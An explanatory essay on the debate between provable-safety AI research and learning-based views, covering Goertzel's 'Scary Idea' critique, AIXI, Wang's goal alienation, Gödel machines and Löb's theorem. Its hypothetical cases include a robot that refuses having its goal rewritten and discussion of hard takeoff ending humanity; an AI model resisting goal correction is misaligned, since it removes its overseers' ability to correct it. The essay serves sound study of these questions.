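# Proving AI safe or raising it to be safe: the dispute between formal safety research and learning-based and embodied views of intelligence

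## What is the disagreement, and where did it come from?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI system that could handle roughly the full range of tasks humans can. Researchers who expect somebody to build it disagree about what would justify trusting it. Some think adequate safety needs mathematical guarantees, or at least a theory of the system precise enough to support them. Others think intelligence and values grow out of learning, experience or life in a body. They believe nobody can prove such a system safe in advance, so people will have to teach it, test it and watch what it does. "The formal side" and "the learning side" are labels for these positions, not organisations, and several researchers hold parts of both.

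The two positions came into direct conflict in a 2010 blog post by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*. Goertzel was working on OpenCog, an open-source project to build AGI, and was an adviser to the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small non-profit. He disputed a belief common around the institute that progress toward advanced AGI without a design for "provably non-dangerous AGI" will very probably end the human race. He named this belief the "Scary Idea".

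Goertzel had found no clear argument for this in print, although he had at least skimmed everything that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known thinker, had written on the subject. So he assembled one himself, in his own words and quoting nobody, from four premises:

1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would very probably not be friendly to humans.
2. Human value is complex and fragile, so an AGI with only roughly human values may soon drift into something with little or no respect for ours.
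3. Once AGI reaches a certain level, a "hard takeoff" is fairly likely: the system improves itself again and again, and its intelligence rises too fast for people to respond.
4. A hard takeoff that does not start from a provably friendly design will very probably produce a system that does not respect the right of humans to exist.

He granted that the argument makes sense for anyone who accepts its premises. He called the first premise reasonably plausible but was not convinced. He doubted the second because human values have changed throughout history, already take many forms, and seemed to him fairly robust. He thought the third, a hard takeoff, was possible but could not confidently estimate its probability. He considered it very unlikely before some system had clearly shown the intelligence of a very clever human, and he expected progress to that point to be somewhat gradual. He had no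 strong sense of how probable the fourth premise was.

The conclusion depends mostly on the last two premises, because their probabilities multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives even odds to a hard takeoff and even odds that an unproven design would then turn out badly. The risk along that path is one in four, well short of "highly likely". Goertzel similarly complained that his opponents had shown that something frightening was possible but talked as if they had shown it was probable. One in four is still a worrying risk, though, and Goertzel agreed that AGI could, in the worst case, wipe out humanity. His doubts give more reason to reject the near-certainty of the Scary Idea than to think the danger is small.

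He also noticed that people rarely explained what "provably" meant. He suggested it meant that an AGI's safety follows from mathematical arguments together with assumptions that some responsible party finds reasonable. He doubted that anyone could build such an AGI within realistic computing limits, and proposed learning about machine ethics by building and studying early systems instead.

### The terms

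Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system satisfies its specification, which is a precise statement of the property to be proved. A proof reasons from stated assumptions to a conclusion, and each step follows a rule that a person or a computer can check.

In the early 1960s, John McCarthy, an American computer scientist and a founder of AI, argued that programmers should prove that a program meets its specification, and have another program check the proof, instead of testing it on cases they hope are typical. He later put the paper online as *Towards a Mathematical Science of Computation* (1996). In *Debug Proofs Instead of Programs* (1985), he compared ordinary testing to verifying a theorem by substituting numbers into it.

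*The Very Idea of Program Verification* (McCarthy, 1989) uses the example of a program that helps an airport control tower with landings. The program receives requests to land, detects whether an aircraft has left the runway, and tells pilots when they may land. One possible specification is that it never clears an aircraft to land until the previous one has landed and left the runway. A tester could run ten thousand simulated arrivals without a violation and still not be certain that the program would meet the specification in an untested sequence.

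A verifier instead begins with the program's starting state, where the rule holds because nobody has a clearance. The verifier then shows that, for each instruction, if the rule held before the instruction ran, it holds afterwards. The instruction that issues clearances, for example, runs only when the program's records show the runway free. The rule therefore holds after any number of steps and for every possible sequence of arrivals. McCarthy credited Alan Turing and John von Neumann with early proofs of this type, on small programs.

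None of this shows that the aircraft land safely, which depends on whether the sensors work, whether pilots obey, and whether some aircraft are flying outside the system. McCarthy thought mathematics could in principle address this larger question, but only within a mathematical theory of how pilots and aircraft behave. In a later mailing-list message, *What is a proof?* (2009), he added that some of the facts required might be social. He also pointed out that engineers had used verification for years, especially after a notorious division error in an Intel chip. The method works, but nobody has a precise statement of "safe for humanity" to serve as the specification for AGI, or an agreed theory of the world in which the AGI would act.

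On the other side of the dispute, learning means that a system's behaviour comes from data or experience instead of from rules that a programmer wrote. In the neural networks behind current AI, training adjusts a huge set of numbers until the outputs improve, and no engineer chose what any of them should stand for. Embodiment means having a body, physical or simulated, through which a system senses and acts, but the word also refers to the stronger thesis that intelligence depends on having one. Emergence is the appearance in a whole system of abilities or behaviour that nobody wrote into its parts, as when a traffic jam forms among drivers who all want to keep moving. If a machine's behaviour arises in these ways, its designers can know every component exactly and still lack the description of that behaviour that a useful safety proof would have to start from.

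### Older roots

Both sides can claim Turing as a forerunner. In his essay on whether machines can think, Turing (1950) estimated that about sixty people, working steadily for fifty years, might program a machine to pass for human in conversation, if none of their work had to be thrown away. He wanted a quicker method, and suggested programming the mind of a child and then educating it.

The teacher would use rewards and punishments to make the machine more likely to repeat what it did just before a reward and less likely to repeat what it did just before a punishment. Turing saw that such signals carry very little information, so the teacher would also need a language for giving orders. He warned that the teacher would often know very little about what was going on inside the pupil, but could still predict its behaviour to some extent. He also wrote that learned processes do not give complete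 certainty of result, because if they did, the machine could never unlearn them. These views are close to the learning side's position today. Turing was not very concerned about embodiment, because the education of Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, showed him that teaching works wherever teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions.

Turing also mentioned a child machine with a complete system of logical inference built in, and a school of AI grew up around logic. McCarthy, in *John McCarthy's Home Page*, describes his 1958 paper *Programs with Common Sense* as probably the first on "logical AI", which uses logic to represent information in a computer's memory. Such a program stores sentences such as "the car is at home" and deduces from them what to do. This approach is attractive for safety because an engineer can read the machine's beliefs and goals and reason about what follows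 from them.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought the approach left out most of the mind. The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, hired him to evaluate the AI work of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. Dreyfus concluded that their programs solved certain specific problems but gave no insight into intelligence itself (Brey, 2001). His report, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965), named three human abilities that programs of this type leave out: keeping a vague awareness of what lies at the edge of attention, telling the essential from the accidental, and tolerating ambiguity. He argued that progress on activities that need these abilities would have to wait for an entirely different sort of computer, whose only existing prototype was the human brain. Newell and Simon attacked the report vigorously, and Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology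 (MIT) wrote a long rebuttal, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*.

Dreyfus was criticising a method more than the idea of a thinking machine, and a rival method already existed. He and his brother Stuart, an engineer, later wrote that AI began with two schools. One took problem solving as its model of intelligence and used logic, while the other took learning as its model, used statistics, and tried to simulate the interactions of neurons.

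Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, challenged the logical school by building robots. The usual design had a central reasoner that received descriptions of the world from perception modules and sent commands to the limbs. In *Intelligence Without Representation*, Brooks (1991) replaced this with layers that ran in parallel, each connecting perception directly to action, with no central part. His robots moved around ordinary offices without supervision. Critics often took him to be rejecting internal representations altogether, as he acknowledged in later writing. A published reply, *Intelligence without Robots*, accepted his interest in complete agents in real environments but argued that they didn't need to be robots, because an operating system or a database could serve as the environment at much lower cost. This objection holds up well now that many AI agents act in software, though whether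 that counts as embodiment depends on how broadly the word is defined.

From the 1970s, AI researchers jokingly called the two sides of this split "neats" and "scruffies", terms usually credited to Roger Schank. Neats wanted elegant systems with provable properties, while scruffies combined whatever mechanisms worked and expected intelligence to be messy. The labels described how people liked to build AI and had little to do with its dangers, which few people on either side studied yet.

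### Friendly AI and the AGI conferences

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) used "Friendly AI" for AI systems that make real-world plans and whose actions benefit humans and do not harm them. Yudkowsky set two strict conditions. A solution may not rely on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because that will fail in the long run, and designers should assume that nobody can restrain the AI by force. Under these conditions, safety has to come from the AI's goals, and confinement and off-switches are at best a supplement. Yudkowsky also required a Friendly AI to work out what to do without explicit instructions for every situation. Ideally, it would act well even where a programmer had described the friendly action wrongly.

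His opening chapters are about design and goal architecture, not proof, and the book includes a section on teaching friendliness. Goertzel endorsed it as "the most intelligent writing about AI that I've read in many years". The quarrel of 2010 therefore developed later. By then, according to Goertzel, the institute's research group was doing no practical AGI work, which was consistent with believing that a design had to be proved safe first. The institute later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

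Most AI research of the 2000s aimed at narrow tasks. Goertzel founded a conference series for people who held the older goal of building general intelligence, and it has met under the name AGI since 2008. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) credits the term to an earlier writer, Gubrud. Many participants worked on cognitive architectures, which are designs for a whole mind with memory, learning, reasoning and motivation. The 2008 volume, which Goertzel edited with Pei Wang and Stan Franklin, already included a paper by him and Stephan Bugaj on stages of ethical development in AGI systems, whose title implies that machine morality matures.

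### Two questions, not one

Not everyone who rejected formal proofs of safety was an optimist about AI. The economist Robin Hanson rejected the formal programme but expected much of what it was meant to avert. In *Goertzel on Friendly AI*, his reply to Goertzel on Overcoming Bias, he doubted that a single machine could suddenly take over the world, and doubted even more that a provably friendly design would restrain it if it did. But he thought competition would inevitably produce future creatures with values unlike ours, and he saw little point in trying to prevent this any time soon.

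Hanson's case suggests separating what a person thinks intelligence is from how hard that person expects safety to be. The comparison includes Yudkowsky, Goertzel and four other researchers. David Dalrymple led the design of Safeguarded AI, a British government-funded programme that aims to surround powerful AI with mathematical checks. Wang is a computer scientist who builds a reasoning system called NARS. Steven Byrnes studies how the brain's learning and drives might carry over to AGI. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, was Meta's chief AI scientist for years. Each entry summarises a long-held position in a line or two.

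| | What is intelligence? | How hard will safety be? |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | The power to steer events toward preferred outcomes, with ideal reasoning as the standard | Extremely hard; he expects catastrophe if people build superhuman AI with present methods |
| Dalrymple | His safeguards are designed to work without a full theory of the mind inside | Hard, but open to a large engineering effort built on world models, specifications and proofs |
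| Goertzel | An emergent product of many interacting processes of learning and reasoning | Serious but manageable, if experiment and theory advance together |
| Wang | Adaptation with too little knowledge, time and computing power | Beyond any guarantee; much depends on how people educate the system |
| Byrnes | Learning within a lifetime, steered by innate drives | Very hard; nobody yet knows which drives would make a brain-like AGI safe |
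| LeCun | Prediction and planning with a learned model of the world | Ordinary engineering, with built-in objectives and guardrails that improve step by step |

Yudkowsky and Dalrymple both want stronger evidence of safety than good behaviour in tests, but they disagree about whether anyone can provide it in time. Byrnes and LeCun are further apart, although both think that a capable mind learns most of what it knows and that its built-in motives are central. LeCun treats choosing those motives as a design task that engineers can refine as they go. Byrnes considers it an unsolved scientific problem, and thinks that a learner becomes more dangerous if it grows more capable before anyone solves it.

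## What does each side think intelligence is?

Whether a mind becomes more dangerous as it grows more capable depends partly on what "capable" means. Formal safety research treats intelligence as success at reaching goals, and compares every real mind with a perfect one that mathematics can describe exactly. The learning-based and embodied view treats intelligence as what a limited creature needs to cope with a world it only partly understands. These definitions lead to different answers about whether a mind that keeps learning also keeps its original goals, and much of the safety dispute depends on that question.

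### Intelligence as a score

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gives the best-known formal definition of intelligence. Legg and Hutter collected psychologists' definitions of human intelligence and condensed them into one: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned this sentence into an equation.

An agent sends actions to an environment, which sends back observations and a reward, a number that indicates how well the agent is doing. Legg and Hutter used rewards because many machines, like dogs, cannot understand an explanation of what to do but can be trained with rewards. Nearly any task fits this format. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show, and keeps the coins if the guess is right.

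The equation is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π (pi) is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each action in view of everything that has happened so far.
- μ (mu) is one environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward in view of the same history.
- E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
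- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity: the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that describes it.
- Υ (upsilon) is the result, the agent's "universal intelligence".

The term 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for every extra bit of complexity. If one environment has a complexity of 10 bits and another has 12, the first counts four times as much. An agent with an expected reward of 0.9 in the first and 0.1 in the second therefore scores higher than an agent with 0.5 and 1.0, although its unweighted total is lower (1.0 against 1.5).

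This weighting is a version of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Legg and Hutter illustrate it with the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people continue with 10, but a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next. Intelligence tests count 10 as correct, so they already reward a preference for simplicity. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the link between intelligence and good decisions but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for the mathematics. Simplicity also depends on the programming language used for the descriptions. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that a different language can change which of two agents ranks higher, though they expect little effect on highly intelligent agents.

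The score gives sensible results in easy cases. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it does one complicated thing very well and fails at everything else. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions led to reward after which observations scores higher, since it can exploit simple patterns in almost any environment, and it scores higher still if it also plans two steps ahead. Legg and Hutter were unsure how a human would score. The brain is specialised for human senses, and they thought some learning algorithms might score nearly as high, or even higher.

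### The perfect agent

Hutter had already described the agent with the highest possible score, which he called AIXI. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about the world it is in, and initially gives simpler ones more weight. After each observation, it raises the weight of the hypotheses that predicted the observation well and lowers the weight of the rest. It then works through every possible sequence of future actions and results, and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

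Suppose AIXI plays the coin game, and consider two of its hypotheses, that the coins are fair and that each lands heads nine times in ten. If the biased coins take five more bits to describe, the biased hypothesis starts with 1/32 of the weight of the fair one. Two fair coins both land heads 25 per cent of the time, and two biased coins 81 per cent, so each double head multiplies the relative weight of the biased hypothesis by 3.24. After three double heads in a row, the biased hypothesis has slightly more weight than the fair one, and AIXI changes its guess from one head to two.

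Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can calculate K for every environment and a search through all possible futures would take impossibly long. Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* names uncomputability as the model's major drawback. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) examines how far AIXI is from being computable. It proposes that any ideal agent should at least be "limit computable", meaning that a program could keep revising its answer and eventually settle on the right one, even if nobody could tell when it had settled. Standard AIXI fails this test, but an agent that accepts a result within a small margin of the best one passes.

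The claim that AIXI is optimal has also weakened. Legg and Hutter reported a proof that it reaches the best possible performance wherever a general agent could do so. But as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains, later results, including one by Jan Leike and Hutter, showed that this depends on the weights AIXI starts with. Leike and Hutter gave the agent a "dogmatic" starting belief that the environment will never reward it again if it departs from a certain routine. The agent therefore sticks to the routine and never discovers that the belief is false. So even an agent with unlimited computing power needs sensible starting beliefs, and AIXI's definition does not guarantee them.

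### Can a limited mind approximate a perfect one?

Luke Muehlhauser, who was running the Singularity Institute in 2012, still thought such ideals should guide the building of real machines. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), he said that to give an AI the most accurate possible picture of reality, he would use computable approximations of Solomonoff induction and Bayesian decision theory, the two theories that AIXI combines. Solomonoff induction makes predictions by giving simpler hypotheses more weight, and Bayesian decision theory uses probabilities to choose the action with the best expected result.

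Earlier in the exchange, Goertzel had objected that the usual mathematical arguments for reasoning with probabilities do not apply to minds with limited computing power. One axiom behind those arguments requires, roughly, that different ways of reaching a conclusion give it the same probability. A doctor who estimates the chance of a disease first from symptoms and then from a blood test will often get two different numbers. She can reconcile those two, but could never reconcile all her beliefs this way. Goertzel used probability in OpenCog alongside other methods, but doubted that it deserved a special status.

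Muehlhauser answered that finite beings can approximate perfect probabilistic reasoning even though they cannot achieve it. He thought science had done better than faith and tradition because it came closer to this ideal. Goertzel called this account of science naive.

The computability result gives Muehlhauser some support, since a program can approach a nearly optimal agent. But it can do so only without a deadline, and real minds have deadlines. The ideal is useful for finding faults, such as a system assigning a 70 per cent chance to rain and a 50 per cent chance to no rain. It is much less useful for deciding which of a million calculations to skip when one second is left, and designing a practical mind involves many such decisions.

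### Intelligence as coping with too little

Pei Wang's *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* describes intelligence as the capacity to adapt to an environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. By this he means that the system has fixed speed and memory, new tasks can arrive at any moment and need an answer in time, and those tasks may be about anything. A nurse who decides which patients in an emergency department to treat first works under all three conditions. Her attention is limited, patients arrive while she is busy, and the next one may have a problem she has never seen.

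Wang contrasts intelligence with computation, in which a program follows a fixed procedure from a given input to the correct output. A sorting program sorts perfectly but learns nothing, so he does not count it as intelligent. His own reasoning system, NARS, combines small reasoning steps as it runs, based on its current beliefs and the time available, instead of following a fixed procedure for each type of problem. It may therefore handle the same problem differently on two occasions.

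AIXI is never short of time or memory, so by Wang's definition it is not intelligent. Wang points out that people do not usually admire someone for solving a problem by trying every possibility, which is basically what AIXI does. Legg and Hutter had already discussed an earlier version of his definition and called resource limits in a definition "either superfluous, or wrong". They argued that if limits are unavoidable, a definition need not mention them, and that if somebody found a way around them, it would be odd to deny that the enormously powerful machines that resulted were intelligent. They added that a rat with human abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller.

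Wang replied in his online book, *A General Theory of Intelligence*. He accepted that every theory simplifies, but argued that a theory loses much of its relevance if it leaves out a defining feature of its subject. He also argued that a limited system does not necessarily become more like an unlimited one as it gains resources.

Part of this dispute is about the word "intelligence", and Muehlhauser treated it that way. In a second exchange, *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (Muehlhauser and Wang, 2012), he explained that by intelligence he meant the efficient use of resources to achieve goals, and that Wang was free to call this something else. A machine that is very good at achieving goals could be dangerous whatever anyone calls it. But Wang's point about convergence doesn't depend on which word they use. A theorem about AIXI applies to an agent with unlimited computation, and anyone who wants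 to apply it to a real machine has to show separately that it still holds.

Wang's definition also has a weakness, because it counts an adjustment as adaptive if it makes sense given past experience, even if the future turns out differently and the adjustment makes things worse. In their reply to Wang, *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Matthew Crosby and Henry Shevlin suggested giving success at tasks a slightly larger role, as people do when they judge animals or human experts. Success matters a great deal for safety, because a system that adapts sensibly but achieves little is not much of a threat.

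Wang also rejects the idea of a "superintelligence" beyond human comprehension. He argues that if intelligence is a set of principles, and people understand them well enough to build a machine that follows them, the machine will remain comprehensible even where it outperforms its makers. This offers limited reassurance, because someone can understand the principles of chess perfectly and still lose every game to a computer.

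### Bodies

Other critics of the formal picture object to the way it separates a mind from its surroundings. In Legg and Hutter's framework, an agent can have any sensors and limbs, because these only carry signals in and out. Supporters of the embodied view, which the philosopher Francisco Varela and his colleagues set out in *The Embodied Mind* (1991), think cognition is organised around sensing and acting from the beginning.

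To catch a high ball, for example, a baseball player could in principle estimate its speed and angle, calculate where it will land, and run there. Michael McBeath and colleagues (1995) argued that players use an easier method, running along a path that keeps the ball's apparent motion in a straight line. A player who manages this reaches the landing spot without having predicted it. Researchers still disagree about which visual cue players use, but on any account of this type, the player's movement replaces calculations that a planner would otherwise make. Brooks's robots, which linked perception directly to action, applied a similar idea.

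The formal framework can describe this player, since a running strategy is also a rule that connects observations with actions. But it doesn't explain why the strategy needs so little computation, which depends on the player having eyes and legs and being on the same field as the ball. The embodied view is therefore stronger as an account of how limited creatures manage with so little computation than as a claim that intelligence is impossible without a body. Wang takes a middle position. In his exchange with Muehlhauser, he lists an AI's body, first motives and experience among the things that shape what it becomes.

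### Does "emergence" explain anything?

In his 2010 post, republished by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), Goertzel strongly suspected that any system with high general intelligence and realistic computing resources would need "a nontrivial degree of fundamental unpredictability". He said that neuroscience and his own design and theoretical work all suggested this, but he did not give the argument there. He had sketched a design called GOLEM that might be provably safe, but it needed far too much computing power to be practical.

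People who share this outlook often say that intelligence emerges from the interaction of simpler parts. Yudkowsky criticized the word in a 2007 post, *The Futility of Emergence*, arguing that people who used it felt they had explained something when they had only named it. Practically everything larger than a quark arises from the interaction of smaller parts, he wrote, so calling something emergent rules out almost nothing. He suggested deleting the word to see what changes. For example, "Intelligence is an emergent product of neurons" becomes "Intelligence is a product of neurons", with no loss of information. He had no objection to saying that something emerges from a particular mechanism, as long as the speaker then describes the mechanism.

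This criticism of emergence as an explanation is right. The best reply is that the word can be used to make a claim about prediction instead. The philosopher Mark Bedau used it this way in *Weak Emergence* (1997), where a property of a whole system is weakly emergent if it follows from the parts and their rules but can be discovered only by simulating the system step by step. His examples included the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off at each step according to how many of their neighbours are on. The rules fit in a few lines, yet no general method can tell for every starting pattern whether it will eventually die out. If a trained mind is like this, its designers may know every rule and still have to run it to see what it does.

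That would undermine some safety proofs but not all. In the Game of Life, no effect can spread by more than one cell per step, so a pattern cannot disturb a cell a hundred squares away in fewer than a hundred steps. Proving this does not require predicting what the pattern will do. The unpredictability Goertzel describes therefore rules out a safety proof only if it extends to the property being proved, and he did not show that it must.

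Muehlhauser thought some important properties of a powerful mind would be predictable. He gave Wang the example of a superintelligent machine whose only final goal is to finish the video game *Super Mario Bros.* within thirty minutes. Nobody could foresee every move it would make, he said, but people could be fairly confident that it would finish. This prediction depends on knowing the machine's goal and on that goal staying the same.

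### Does a learning mind keep its goals?

A final goal is something a system pursues for its own sake. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that, in principle, an agent could have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it was. He called this the orthogonality thesis because, on this view, intelligence and goals vary independently, like two axes at right angles. Legg and Hutter's measure also separates intelligence from goals, since an agent scores well by collecting reward, whatever the environment rewards.

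Goertzel was uneasy about this, although his own working definition of intelligence, "achieving complex goals in complex environments", also separates ability from goals. He told Muehlhauser that reshaping every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse still seemed to him a stupid goal. Muehlhauser answered that it was stupid only by the standard of Goertzel's own goals. Goertzel's later objection was better. He said the thesis concerns what is possible in principle, while in practice certain levels of intelligence may tend to come with certain kinds of goal. He is right that showing something is possible does not show how likely it is, but he had no evidence that greater intelligence tends to bring goals that are good for people.

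Wang considered intelligence "morally neutral" and accepted that designers could give an AI any goals at first. In their April 2012 exchange, he and Muehlhauser disagreed about what happens afterwards.

Wang began by saying that a friendly AI would result mainly from education. He wrote that designers could not guarantee a safe AI, just as parents could not guarantee that their baby would never become a criminal. Muehlhauser replied that a very wide range of agents, including those that fit Wang's definition, would adopt certain intermediate goals because these help with almost any final goal. He wasn't sure that they disagreed about education, since the approach he favoured also involved an AI learning human values.

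Wang answered that an adaptive system's goals change with its experience. The system uses its beliefs to derive new goals from old ones, and because those beliefs may be wrong, the new goals need not follow logically from the old. To control which goals it ends up with, a designer would have to control everything it experiences, which is practically impossible. Even a system with perfect goals could do harm through ignorance in an unfamiliar situation. Fixing a system's goals, knowledge and resources might guarantee its safety, but in Wang's view it would then be an ordinary computer and no longer intelligent.

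Muehlhauser accepted that an AI's intermediate goals would change, but he used Bostrom's argument that an agent has a reason to prevent changes to its final goals, because it is more likely to achieve its present ones if it still has them in the future. Wang ended the exchange the next day without answering this point, and said that they had made their different beliefs clear.

His answer has to come from his *A General Theory of Intelligence*, which describes a process he calls "goal alienation". For example, a household robot might start with the goal of keeping an elderly woman healthy. It learns that people her age often trip over things, and derives the goal of keeping the floor clear. If it works like NARS, then before acting on this new goal it raises a number that records how desirable a clear floor is, taking all its goals into account. The number also rises because a clear floor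 serves other goals, such as cleaning quickly and earning visitors' praise for a tidy house. Once the number is high enough, the robot pursues a clear floor as a goal in its own right, and it keeps no permanent record that the purpose was to protect the woman.

A year later, her doctor tells her to exercise every day with a mat and light weights, which she leaves out on the floor. The robot keeps putting them away, and she gives up exercising. The derived goal now works against the goal it came from, even though each step made sense when it happened and the robot has not malfunctioned or rebelled.

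Bostrom's argument predicts a different robot, one that values a clear floor only for its effect on the woman's health. When the evidence changes, this robot leaves the mat alone. Suppose someone offers to rewrite it to value tidiness for its own sake. It estimates that she has a 90 per cent chance of staying healthy if it keeps its present goal and a 70 per cent chance if it accepts the change. It refuses because it judges the offer by its present goal, which is her health.

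The second robot, unlike the first, must have a final goal it can tell apart from the rest, remember what each derived goal is for, and see a change in its goals coming in time to stop it. Wang denies that a limited mind can count on any of these. Bostrom's argument shows that an agent would have a motive to protect its goals, but not that it would be able to. Many people who never wanted to care more about money than about their families have ended up doing so through a long series of small decisions they never saw as a change of values.

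Wang's argument has a gap too. He says it would be very inefficient, if not impossible, for a system with limited resources to keep track of where all its goals came from. But a modern computer can attach a note to each goal using almost no memory or computation. Repeatedly checking whether each derived goal still serves its purpose takes far more computation, but a designer could reserve that effort for the few goals that matter most. Wang would object that a system limited to goals it could prove consistent with the original ones would have no intelligence left, since he regards art, play and much of human ambition as alienated goals. That objection applies to checking every goal, but it doesn't show that a system would become stupid if it regularly checked whether the woman was still healthy.

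So whether a system protects its goals probably depends on how people build it, and could change as the system grows. A system with plenty of memory and a clear record of its purposes could protect its goals better than NARS can, but it might still choose to change them. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, describe an AGI that has reason to alter its own goals. It could have such a reason if other agents can inspect its goals and will cooperate only with a system that has certain ones.

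Neither robot is safe by default. If Muehlhauser is right, a powerful AI will defend whatever final goals it has, including any that its designers got wrong, so they would need to get the goals right before the AI became powerful. If Wang is right, good goals at the start are not enough, and somebody has to keep watching and teaching the AI. Wang did not think AI would inevitably get out of control, because every alienated goal still comes from an earlier goal and a belief, and teachers can influence beliefs. In *Motivation Management in AGI Systems*, also from 2012, he argued that an AGI should always have several separately specified goals, some of them vague and only partly achievable.

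Goertzel later looked for a position between the two. *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (Goertzel, 2024) proposes "metagoals", goals about how a system's other goals may change. One set aims to keep those goals stable while the system modifies itself fairly freely, and the other lets them evolve but controls the pace. A slow pace would give people time to notice that the robot had started prioritizing the floor over the woman, though they would still have to decide which changes to allow.

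## What did the search for provably safe self-improvement find?

Formal safety researchers took up, as one of their first technical problems, how to keep an AI's goals intact while it rewrites its own code. They expected a powerful AI to improve itself many times, with each version building the next, so a mistake in the first version could pass to every later one.

In a strategy conversation recorded by MIRI (2013), Yudkowsky called each self-modification "a potentially critical failure". He worried more about goals than about beliefs. An AI that starts to believe objects fall upward will make bad predictions, and the parts of it that still work can detect the error. But if a faulty rewrite turns an AI that protects forests into one that maximises timber, its predictions can all remain accurate, so they give no warning that the goal has changed. Yudkowsky guessed that getting the top-level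 description of the goals right would be 10 per cent of the work, and that the other 90 per cent would be designing the rest of the AI so that this description kept working as the AI improved.

Small risks also accumulate. Suppose each rewrite has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of corrupting the AI's goals. After a thousand rewrites, the chance that the original goals survive is about 37 per cent. Yudkowsky thought proof could avoid this. In a 2005 comment reprinted in MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013), he wrote that if the underlying logic is consistent, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten steps.

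Two machine-learning researchers in the 2013 conversation, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei (later a co-founder of Anthropic), were not convinced. Steinhardt argued that the world changes constantly, so an AI that could not cope with change would fail long before it became dangerous. Yudkowsky answered with the example of an AI that has always made people happy because it had no other way to make them smile. Once it can produce smiles directly, it stops making anyone happy. The AI has coped with the change, but its programmers were wrong about its goal. This is a good answer about goals, but the wider argument also assumes that an AI makes many deep changes to itself faster than people can inspect them.

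### A machine that waits for a proof

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist in Switzerland, had already designed a machine that rewrites itself only after finding a proof that the change is an improvement. He described it in *Gödel Machines*, a technical report first issued in 2003, and named it after the logician Kurt Gödel. Its initial software contains axioms that describe the hardware, the software itself and whatever is known about the environment. It also has a utility function that scores outcomes and a proof searcher. The searcher works systematically through pairs of possible programs and proofs until it finds a proof that running the paired program to rewrite the software will increase the expected score.

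A Gödel machine might plan parcel deliveries and earn a point for each parcel that arrives on time. If its searcher finds a faster way of planning routes, the machine must prove, before installing it, that switching now will earn more points than keeping the present software and continuing to search. A good trial result is not enough. The comparison accounts for the chance that further search would find something even better, so a rewrite that passes this test is the best choice available by the machine's own standard. The machine can rewrite any part of its software this way. Schmidhuber's short history of AI, *2006* (2007), mentions that the machine may even destroy its proof searcher if it can prove that this is worthwhile.

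The Gödel machine can make only those improvements whose value it can prove. Useful changes to a learning program rarely come with such a proof, since their value depends on data nobody has seen yet. Later systems, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, borrow the name but judge changes by testing them. Schmidhuber co-wrote the paper on one of these systems, *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, with Wang, Piękos and colleagues. It describes the system as an approximation of the optimal self-improver that works by searching among coding agents.

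The other limit matters more for safety. The machine's guarantee applies to whatever utility function its user chose. The delivery planner earns points for punctual parcels, so it may provably improve at delivering them on time while its vans drive dangerously.

### Löb's theorem

Suppose the delivery machine could replace its proof searcher with a faster one. It can't work out in advance everything the new searcher will prove, because then it wouldn't need the new searcher. *Vingean Reflection*, by the MIRI researchers Fallenstein and Soares, studies the general problem of how an agent can reason reliably about a more intelligent future version of itself. The name refers to Vernor Vinge, a novelist who found that he couldn't write convincingly about characters much smarter than himself. The agent needs a general reason to trust its successor, but the most obvious one is unavailable.

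The first agent, A, and its successor, B, use the same mathematical theory, T, a set of axioms and rules strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. Both take an action only if T proves that the action is safe. A therefore knows that B will do only what T proves safe. To conclude that B's actions will be safe, A also needs the principle that if T proves an action is safe, then it is safe.

In 1955 the mathematician Martin Löb showed that T can prove a statement of the form "if T proves P, then P" only when T can already prove P. To see why, let P be "this rewrite is safe", and suppose T proves "if T proves P, then P".

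1. Gödel found a way to write sentences that refer to themselves. His method gives a sentence S that means "if T proves S, then P".
2. Suppose T proves S. Anyone can check a proof mechanically, and T is strong enough to describe the check, so T also proves "T proves S". Together with S, this gives P. T can follow this whole argument, so it proves "if T proves S, then T proves P".
3. By the starting assumption, T also proves "if T proves P, then P". Joining this to the result of step 2 gives "if T proves S, then P".
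4. That sentence is S itself, so T has now proved S.
5. Because T has proved S, it also proves "T proves S". Combined with S, this gives P.

T has now proved that the rewrite is safe, but no step of the argument used any fact about the rewrite. The same steps would also prove that a rewrite that deletes every safety rule is safe, or that 1 equals 2. A theory that could prove that everything it proves is true would therefore prove every statement, including contradictions, so no consistent theory of this strength can prove this about itself.

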